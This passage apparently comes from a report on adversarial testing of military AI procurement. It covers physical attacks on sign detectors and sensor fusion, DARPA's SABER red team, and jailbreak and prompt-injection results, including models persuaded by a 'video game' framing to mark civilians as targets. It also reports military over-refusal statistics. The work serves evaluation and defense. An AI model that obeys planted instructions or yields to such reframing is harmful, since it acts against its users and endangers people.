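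The 71.2 percent figure was also misleading as a measure of the attack on the detector, YOLOv2. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest the detector never found the unaltered sign either. Counting those misses as successes credits the attack with failures that would have happened without it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed attacks for the whole chain, with two changes. They optimized only over distances that matter, from the furthest point at which the detector can find the sign to the point where braking comes too late. They also matched the sign sizes used in the optimization to those a moving camera records. A sign's size in the image, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed sees small sizes for longer than large ones. The probability of using size *s<sub>i</sub>* is

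$$p(s_i)=\frac{1/s_i^2}{\sum_k 1/s_k^2}$$

A sign 30 pixels wide therefore appears in the optimization four times as often as one 60 pixels wide. Earlier attacks used all sizes equally often.

| Detector | Success per frame, original attack | Success per frame, redesigned attack | Speed (mph) | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 25 | 0% | 100% |
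| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 25 | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 35 | 0% | 100% |

*The 10 percent result for YOLOv5 needed a further change to the attack's loss. Each violation rate comes from ten simulated runs.*

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 had a lower per-frame success rate than the original attack on YOLOv2, but only the redesigned attack caused violations. Per-frame success rate is therefore a poor way to rank attacks by their effect on driving.

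The simulation probably understates the effect of some attacks, because it dropped detections at random within each distance range. On a real road, misses may cluster, and clustered misses are more likely to make a tracker drop the sign. Some attacks also work against the whole chain without redesign. A printed T-shirt pattern from an earlier study caused the simulated car to hit a pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs, and a redesigned version raised this to about 82 percent.

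### Commercial vehicles

Wang, Xie and colleagues tried published attacks on four car models from best-selling US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in February 2025). They computed each attack on a publicly available detector, printed it, and tested whether the car's display still showed the sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

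Yet some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular car. The original paper on one of these attacks had reported a success rate of less than 20 percent when the attack was transferred to another model, so the laboratory result understated the danger to that car.

One likely reason for the many failures is that the cars remember signs. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car passes it, however long that takes. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once. With *n* independent moments and a success rate of *p* at each, the chances are

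$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Over 20 moments, an attack that hides a sign 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of hiding it at every moment, while one that creates a false sign 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. When Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some success rates fell from about 50–90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even with white-box access.

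These road tests covered only fixed attacks. The attackers had no access to the cars' models and did not adapt their attacks to the memory, so an enemy who had captured and studied one of these systems might do much better.

### Camera and lidar together

Combining sensors should make an attack harder, but the effect depends on the fusion rule. Suppose an attack hides an object from the camera 90 percent of the time and from the lidar 20 percent of the time, independently. If the system reports an object when either sensor finds it, the attack succeeds 18 percent of the time. If both sensors must agree, it succeeds 92 percent of the time, which is worse than using the camera alone. For attacks that create false objects, requiring agreement is the safer rule.

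A defense that relies on multiple sensors also assumes that an attacker can't fool them all at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption by changing an object's shape. Stickers alter an object's color, which barely affects lidar, but a dent in a traffic cone changes both the camera image and the points the lidar returns.

The attack required a gradient through both sensors, so the researchers built a differentiable simulation of how a shape appears to each. The lidar software also groups points into cells and computes features such as the average height of the points in each cell. A point is either in a cell or not, so this step has no usable gradient, and the researchers replaced it with a smooth approximation.

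In 100 recorded driving scenes, the fusion systems of two open-source driving programs, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, failed to detect the objects more than 91 percent of the time. Lidar detection missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup with both sensors, the attack succeeded 85 to 90 percent of the time. A simulated car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

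Cao and colleagues had white-box access and caused collisions only in simulation, but their results are still strong evidence that a second sensor does not prove robustness. Khan and colleagues found that few studies attack sensor fusion. They also simulated an attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals to make a nonexistent object appear.

### DARPA's SABER program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is trying to measure such effects on military equipment. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited researchers to help build a red team that attacks complete systems under realistic field conditions. Nathaniel Bastian, the program's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly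 focused on the model".

The 24-month program has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. The vehicle will likely have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar and radar. In the second, the red team tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail in missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. The drone will likely have only ordinary and thermal cameras. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses existing tools to set a baseline.

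The red team can combine physical objects, adversarial inputs, computer intrusion and electronic warfare (interfering with sensors or signals). Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, maps eight places to attack. Before deployment, an adversary could manipulate the places where the developers collect training data, break into the database, or tamper with the model. In the field, they could interfere with the sensors, their data links or the model's input feed, probe the model for information, or place a patch or a trigger for a hidden behavior.

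The attack must work through the AI. The red team may steal a model's weights to design a better patch, or corrupt sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly.

The solicitation does not promise the red team passwords or model weights in advance, but DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the exercises will compare white-, gray-, black- and hidden-box access. Hidden-box presumably means that the attacker can't even see the model's outputs. Comparing access levels would help a buyer estimate how much a leak would matter. The FAQ adds that the red team must consider several sensors at once, and that its score will also reflect decisions by a human who supervises the system. The program does not include improving the defenses, but the red team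 will share its findings with the systems' developers.

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

$$\mathrm{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. In the three later experiments, the targets are increases of 10, 20 and 40 percent over the baseline.

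For the drone, Bastian's slides compare the failure rate under attack with the success rate without an attack. Dividing the first rate by the second would lower the red team's score as more missions failed, so the formula makes sense only if both are success rates.

This score measures the red team, so a buyer can't use it to judge the system's robustness. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack that leaves a vehicle with 80 percent of its speed, at a time and cost of 0.5 each, scores 1/0.65, or 1.54. If the team later cuts time and cost to 0.1 each, the score rises to 1/0.45, or 2.22. This 44 percent increase is enough to meet the final target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. An acceptance report should therefore give *P* separately.

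The solicitation also treats laboratory results, where the attacker has full access to the model and its inputs, as an upper limit on what attacks can achieve in the field. This is often reasonable, but tracker hijacking and the tests on commercial cars show that an attack can do more damage to a complete system than one would expect from testing the detector alone.

No results from SABER appear to be public yet. DARPA had planned to start the program in November 2025, but a contract listed by HigherGov, a procurement database, runs from February 2026 to January 2028. If the program began that February, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Kitware, a software company with a $4 million contract, is developing the physical attacks and will take part in field tests (Kitware, 2026). DARPA must approve any publication,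 so some results may never appear.

### What an end-to-end adaptive test needs

The tester needs a copy of the chain to design the attack on, because driving a real vehicle past thousands of trial patches is impractical. A differentiable copy is best, but where a component has no usable gradient, the tester can use BPDA or run a simulator many times and search by trial and error. The tester must then run the final attack on the real chain, because the attack may exploit a flaw that exists only in the copy.

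The objective has to fit the later components too. For a tracker that drops an object after *R* missed frames, one confident detection restarts the count. Lowering the average confidence can therefore fail, and a better objective is to lower the highest confidence in any of the *R* frames:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{1\le t\le R}\; c_t(\delta)$$

Here *c<sub>t</sub>* is the detector's confidence in the object in frame *t*. If the maximum is below the detection threshold, the detector misses the object in every frame.

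The tester should also measure the effect on the mission, such as changes in average speed, missed targets or wrong decisions by the operator. These measurements should be made with the attack, without it, and with a harmless control object, as Cao and colleagues did with the normal cone. As with randomized defenses, ten runs per setting are too few to rule out fairly frequent failures.

Component tests are still necessary to explain why an attack failed. The tester should record the output of every stage and find which stage stopped the attack. In the stop-sign study, the distance measurements showed that the attacks were failing just before the braking point, which is where the redesigned attacks improved most. Deleting the detections by hand also helps. If the vehicle still stops at the sign, perhaps because its map includes the sign, hiding the sign from the detector can't cause a violation,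 and the tester should attack the map or another component instead.

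## Guardrails of language models bought for defense use

Armed forces also buy language models, which the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI excludes along with other generative AI. Guardrails, which keep such a model from obeying harmful or smuggled requests, come in four main kinds:

- refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests;
- filters, usually smaller models, which check the text going into or coming out of the main model and block whatever looks unsafe;
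- system instructions, a standing text that the operator puts before every conversation, for example telling the model to ignore commands it finds in documents;
- limits on tools, which restrict what the model can do in other software, such as which files it can open or whom it can email.

Limits on tools matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

### Misuse and prompt injection

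The buyer needs two tests because guardrails must stop two kinds of adversary. In a jailbreak, the adversary is the user, who tries to make the model do something that its developer or operator has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone who hides instructions in a website or a captured document, which the model may then carry out using the user's access to files and tools.

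An enemy usually can't log in to a military system but can write documents that an intelligence analyst will feed into it. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still follow an instruction in one of those documents to forward a file. A good result on a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that it will ignore instructions planted in documents, and vice versa.

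### What the model should refuse

Refusals that suit the public may not suit a military buyer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that soldiers might ask and a model might refuse. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7 percent, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5 percent.

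The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models, and they chose questions that models were likely to refuse. The refusal rates therefore don't show how often models would refuse soldiers in ordinary work. One of the company's models is a public model with extra military training. It refused 96.7 percent of the questions, almost the same share as the public original, so military training alone evidently doesn't remove refusals.

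*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on questions about military doctrine and found almost no refusals from some large commercial models, such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories of doctrine, although it had answered more of the veterans' questions than any other public model. Since results depend so much on the questions, the buyer should write its own lists of what the model must refuse and must answer, and test both.

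Public models' refusals can be easy to get around. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests in which models marked targets in drone and satellite images. The tests covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). No filter blocked a request, and when a model refused, telling it the task was a game almost always got it to comply. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra selected at least one target 6 percent of the time when asked directly and 92 percent when the request mentioned a video game. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose from 36 to 82 percent.

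The testers used simple rewording and did not design an attack for each model's guardrails. The results show that this was enough to overcome the refusals, but not how a model with stronger guardrails would hold up against a determined attacker.

Whether marking a target is misuse also depends on the user, since an army may have bought the model to do that. For such a buyer, the more serious finding is that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. However, most of the drone scenes were computer-generated, and Vals AI did not evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict.

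### How text differs from images

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks and defenses are harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers, partly because success is harder to define. A classifier's answer either matches the correct label or doesn't, but someone has to judge whether a page of text is harmful. Testers usually leave this to another language model, called a judge.

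Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. If a vendor's filter works much like the judge, the defense can get a nearly perfect score because the judge also misses any harmful text that the filter misses.

The choice of judge can change the results considerably. *MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored several jailbreak methods, counting an attack as successful only if three judges agreed, and some methods' success rates fell sharply. FitzGerald and colleagues found that their judge marked many full answers as refusals, typically because the subject matter triggered the judge's own safety training. They solved this by first searching each answer for phrases such as "I can't" and asking the judge only about answers that contained one.

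Prompt injection against an agent is easier to score, because the tester can check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

Another difference is that text is discrete. An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but no word lies halfway between "open" and "close". The gradient can suggest which words to try, but the attacker still has to test them. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize about 20 words or word fragments. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as close to random. A failed gradient attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier, because the gradient is a poor guide even when nothing masks it.

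Repeating a test is also harder, since vendors often update the models they host without announcing it.

### Eight defenses on small models

Gradient attacks can still defeat defenses on small models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defenses on two agents, using 100 test cases and full access to the models. They chose an attack to suit each defense. One defense rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, so they used an attack that produces readable text. Against detectors, they optimized the attack to fool the agent and the detector together, or alternated between the two.

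The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defense. One detector caught 61 percent of the original attacks on each agent, but it caught 1 percent of the adaptive attacks on one agent and 10 percent on the other.

However, the original attacks had succeeded against the second agent only 9 percent of the time with no added defense. The adapted attacks must have overcome the model's own resistance as well as the added defense, and the results don't show how much each defense protected the agent. Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how the defenses affected ordinary work.

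### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It covers 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack:

- gradient attacks, in this case GCG;
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model trains on the results of its own attempts;
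- automated search, in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores them, for up to 800 queries;
- people, who competed for prizes.

For each defense, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

Three of the defenses change the wording around the input. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document. RPO, a defense against jailbreaks, adds optimized text, but attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98 percent of the time.

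Three other defenses, MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that fixed prompt injections succeeded 2 percent of the time, but automated search succeeded 96 percent of the time. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. The researchers compare these failures to those of image classifiers trained against weak attacks.

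Four of the defenses are filters, and the last two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of prompt injection. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but attacks trained with reinforcement learning bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the document it read probably caused the action. On one model, automated search beat MELON 76 percent of the time without information about its design and 95 percent with full information. A tester without access to the vendor's design would have measured only the 76 percent rate.

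The table shows results for seven of the defenses on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for testing agents.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
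| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

*The figures come from The Attacker Moves Second, rounded to whole percentages. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense.*

No fixed attack in the test succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, whether it had one of these defenses or none. A vendor could therefore have added any of the defenses and truthfully reported that every fixed attack failed, although automated search succeeded 75 percent of the time against the undefended model.

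PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74 to 39 percent. Some of its apparent protection may come from blocking harmless text, so a fair test would first set every filter to the same false-alarm rate.

The researchers conclude that the wording defenses add no protection. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent without reducing the number of tasks completed. The difference may be partly due to chance, since the search's results varied a lot from run to run. A larger query budget might also close the gap.

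Successful searches usually took few queries, with a median of 13 to 110 depending on the model and defense.

### What people found

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

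That comparison favors the human attackers, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Human attackers clearly add something to a test, but a buyer who hires only one may get less than from an automated search.

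The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defense in such a contest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8 percent with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the rates probably depend more on who submitted attacks and how often than on the filter.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another contest, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, but some models much more often than others.

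### Attackers who learn from their attempts

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early government test with adaptive attacks. The target, according to NIST's *Technical Blog*, was an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time and the strongest new one 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so a real attacker might not need to know exactly what the agent is doing.

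The testers then tried attacks with five different goals. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent. If every goal had a 57 percent chance on each independent attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some goals must have been much harder than others. NIST recommends reporting results for each goal because running a malicious program, for example, is much more serious than sending a harmless email.

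*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured how much an attacker gains by learning. Three leading models attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 rounds per attack. The attacker remembered earlier attempts and answers, while the defending model started afresh each round.

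| Defending model | Attack success, first round only | Attack success, up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising at round 15. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues also gave the attacker 15 attempts without memory of earlier ones. It succeeded in 0 of 36 trials, compared with 13 of 36 with memory, so the gain on these scenarios came from learning and not just from more attempts.

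Results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a protected password in 30 of 60 trials and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, Gemini accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score in 26 of 60 trials and Opus in none. A buyer should therefore choose scenarios that resemble the intended use. Results can also depend heavily on one kind of attack. In *APort Vault* (2026), which tested agents that make payments, almost all of the attackers' extra success in longer conversations came from one technique involving forged receipts.

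Stored attacks work much less often on models other than their original target. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the attacks worked 67.2 percent of the time on the original target and 11.8 percent of the time on the other models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 often worked on Gemini, but attacks on Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4. NIST found the same pattern in its contest, where attacks on robust models tended to work on weaker ones but not the reverse. If a tester must use stored attacks, the best ones to start with are those that worked against the most robust models.

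### Stronger automated attackers in 2026

The most recent results come from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. Each attack tried to make the model take a randomly chosen action that was unrelated to the user's request and usually harmless. The results show whether a model obeys planted instructions at all, but they may overstate how often it would take an obviously harmful action.

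With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 percent of the 100 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10 percent. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted in 1 percent each. The open-weight results matter to military buyers because they can run these models on their own closed networks. The researchers had turned off the separate defenses that normally protect the Gemini models, so the results are for the models alone.

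Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack of up to 150 attempts by three weaker Gemini models, but only 87 percent of attacks by a copy of itself. A test that used only an older, weaker model as the attacker could therefore have given it a perfect score.

The attacker also did better when it could learn from one scenario to the next. The strongest attacker normally used a fixed list of strategies, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted up to 150 attempts in 34 percent of scenarios. When the attacker started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked, resistance fell to 5 percent. The 66 percent figure for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a test with a fixed list, so it may be too high.

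Stored attacks from an earlier public contest succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest, based on this result, that human attackers may be reaching their limit. But the figure doesn't measure what people could achieve with new attempts, and the study did not compare its agents directly with people.

### Limiting what an agent can do

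A different approach is to assume that planted instructions will sometimes fool the model and to limit the damage. A government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs.

Some designs make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to summarize a report and email the summary to a commander. The agent plans to open the report, summarize it and send the summary to the commander's address. If the report contains an instruction to email other files to a stranger, the agent can't follow it because the plan has no such step.

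*The Attacker Moves Second* left out defenses that make an agent plan every step in advance, such as CaMeL, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of the paper's scenarios. These defenses protect more strongly than a filter because they don't depend on recognizing hostile text, but they suit fewer tasks. For example, an agent can't plan every step in advance if the user asks it to do whatever an incoming order requires. The paper recommends testing such defenses on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. The buyer should also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.

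Limits on a model's actions don't stop a document from corrupting its answers. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that look up documents to answer questions, where an attacker had planted documents containing false claims. The paper's defense screened new documents, ranked the retrieved ones by trustworthiness and had three different language models vote on the answer. It cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 79 to 1 percent. An adaptive attack that changed only the documents' formatting got all 500 past the screening and succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent against the undefended system.

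The later layers gave little protection because all three models read the same planted documents and made the same mistake. Mohanty and colleagues think it is sounder to have a model answer from each document separately and then combine the answers, which limits how much a few false documents can change the result.

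## What the vendor must disclose to government testers

Mohanty and colleagues built their layered defense and could inspect each layer, so they could explain why it failed. A government tester who receives a sealed product sees only the final output. If an attack fails, the tester can't tell which layer stopped it or how close it came to succeeding. The vendor has this information but may have no duty to share it unless the contract requires it.

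### What an attack builder needs

| What the vendor provides | What the tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture of every model, including detectors and filters | Compute gradients, attack raw scores or internal features, and plant adversarial examples to check the attack |
| Preprocessing code | Include resizing, cleaning and rounding in the gradient, or write a stand-in for BPDA |
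| Detector scores and thresholds | See whether a change brings the input closer to acceptance |
| Distribution of the random choices, and control of the seed | Average over the right choices, and replay a run to find bugs |
| Training method and data | Choose a loss that suits the model, and train a robust classifier for comparison |
| Filter settings and system instructions | Design text to get past the rules the product actually uses |
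| Versions with each protection switched off | Measure what each protection adds, and find the one that stopped an attack |
| Enough queries | Run each search until it stops improving, and repeat it |

Suppose a detector rejects any input that scores above 0.5, and an attack has lowered an input's score from 0.95 to 0.60. A tester who can see the score knows the attack is making progress, but one who sees only two rejections may give up.

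A product with four protections has 16 combinations of protections on and off. Six versions are usually enough to start with: one with everything on, one with everything off, and one with each protection removed in turn. The version with everything off matters because two filters may block the same attacks. Removing either filter alone would then change nothing, and both would look useless. The tester must still run the final attacks on the complete product.

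Query limits can weaken a test without anyone noticing. Square Attack, the score-only attack in AutoAttack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image, or 5 million for 1,000 images. At one query per second, that takes 58 days, and 30 restarts of the same length would take nearly five years. Companies may also block accounts that appear to be attacking the models they host, so the tester needs an exemption while building the attack.

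Access to a defense's design does not always change the buyer's decision. Knowing MELON's design raised the automated search's success rate from 76 to 95 percent, but a buyer would probably have rejected MELON at either rate. Access would have mattered more for the two detectors on digit images that Carlini and Wagner evaded every time, because those detectors caught nearly every attack by someone who didn't know about them.

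Full access seems to matter most for unusual defenses, where a standard attack is most likely to fail even though the model is vulnerable. It matters less for ordinary adversarially trained classifiers, where Square Attack, which uses no gradients, can do about as well as PGD.

### Access terms in the military's manuals

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, covers operational and live fire testing of systems that contain AI. Under it, test organizations work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to:

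- the developer's computing environment;
- training and validation data;
- the models, including their architectures and trained parameters (the weights);
- training methods, including the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings that control how a model learns.

The vendor must disclose enough detail for government testers to evaluate the developer's performance results. A vendor could argue that this doesn't include the detail needed to build attacks, although the manual elsewhere requires live fire testing to include attempts to fool the model. The access terms also don't mention detector thresholds, random choices, filter settings or versions with protections switched off.

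The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), the cyber testing manual that describes acceptance testing, took effect in February 2026 and applies to all of the department's systems. A working group of cyber specialists helps the contracting officer write provisions for:

- physical access to the contractor's facilities, development environments and cloud infrastructure;
- access to the contractor's test laboratories, simulations and digital twins (working computer copies of the system), specifically to support acceptance testing;
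- contractor support for government tests, including tests in the contractor's own facilities with its own tools;
- where applicable, delivery of source code or the right to reverse engineer the software.

The contractor also delivers design information and the data from its own cyber tests.

These provisions are broad but don't name trained weights. Source code is a poor substitute, because a neural network's code may be short while the network's behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A digital twin may not help much either. The driving simulation in the stop-sign study, for example, never ran the detector on images, so nobody could have computed a gradient through it.

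The 2024 and 2026 manuals direct government officials, while a vendor's obligations come from its contract. A contract for a defended model therefore needs to include the model access described in the 2024 manual, the laboratory access and acceptance testing described in the 2026 manual, and the remaining items in the table above. The contract should spell out these terms rather than refer to the manuals, because the department can amend either one.

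### When the government didn't buy the rights

Testers' access depends partly on what the vendor must deliver and partly on what the government may do with it. A contract can give the government broad rights to a model's weights without requiring the vendor to deliver them. It can also require delivery under a license that forbids the tester's intended use.

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the military's additions to the federal purchasing rules, has traditionally based the government's rights on who paid for development. The government can generally use and share material freely if it paid for all of the development, but if the vendor paid, the government has narrower rights and is restricted in sharing the material outside the government. Commercial software normally comes with the vendor's standard license, which may forbid reverse engineering.

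Suppose an army buys a drone whose vendor trained the image classifier with its own money, and the contract requires only a working drone. The testers ask for the weights, but the vendor has no duty to deliver them. The drone carries an encrypted copy, but the license forbids extracting it. Even if the vendor agrees to deliver the weights, the army may have no right to pass them to the outside laboratory that knows how to attack the classifier.

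The army could still buy these rights after signing the contract, but it would be in a weak position to negotiate. Several vendors may compete for the contract, but once it is signed, switching to another drone may mean repeating years of work, so the original vendor can charge more for the rights.

Under the 2024 manual, the program manager must ensure that testers have the trained models, the developer's data and the associated rights they need to evaluate the model. Under the 2026 manual, the program manager sets up the cyber working group before the government commits to a contract or publishes its first request for proposals, which is early enough to include access requirements in the competition.

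The contract should name the model's weights, because the usual legal categories of software and technical data predate modern neural networks. It should let the government run, modify and attack the model and every update to it, and share them with named testers. A license limited to testing should cost less than unrestricted rights, because the government isn't asking to manufacture the product or give it to a competitor.

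### How AI companies have given testers access

Large AI companies have already provided several of the items in the table. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute on safeguards against misuse, including the use of its models to help make weapons. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models.

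Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave US and UK government testers access to its systems at various stages of development. The testers also received non-public configurations and classifier data, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says the work led to concrete security improvements at Anthropic and one other company.

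These arrangements were voluntary, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges, so a company could withdraw access. In 2026, Anthropic did not give the UK institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. eWeek reports that the institute would receive it later, but its findings would then come too late to change the safeguards before launch. A contract gives a military buyer a firmer basis for access.

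Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in certain categories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the nonprofit's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

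Restricting what the tester can see is a bigger problem for an acceptance test than redacting the public version of the report. The buyer needs the complete report, and the contract should guarantee access to it even if the details are never published.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has its own task and access suited to it. The company's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), mentions model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

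Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms:

- Its staff work at OpenAI for six weeks and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while reasoning.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access.
- OpenAI pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
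- Disputes can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings.

Transluce points out that this is not employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that level of access. However, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Acceptance testers should keep the same record, because a buyer can't interpret a failed attack without knowing what access the attacker had.

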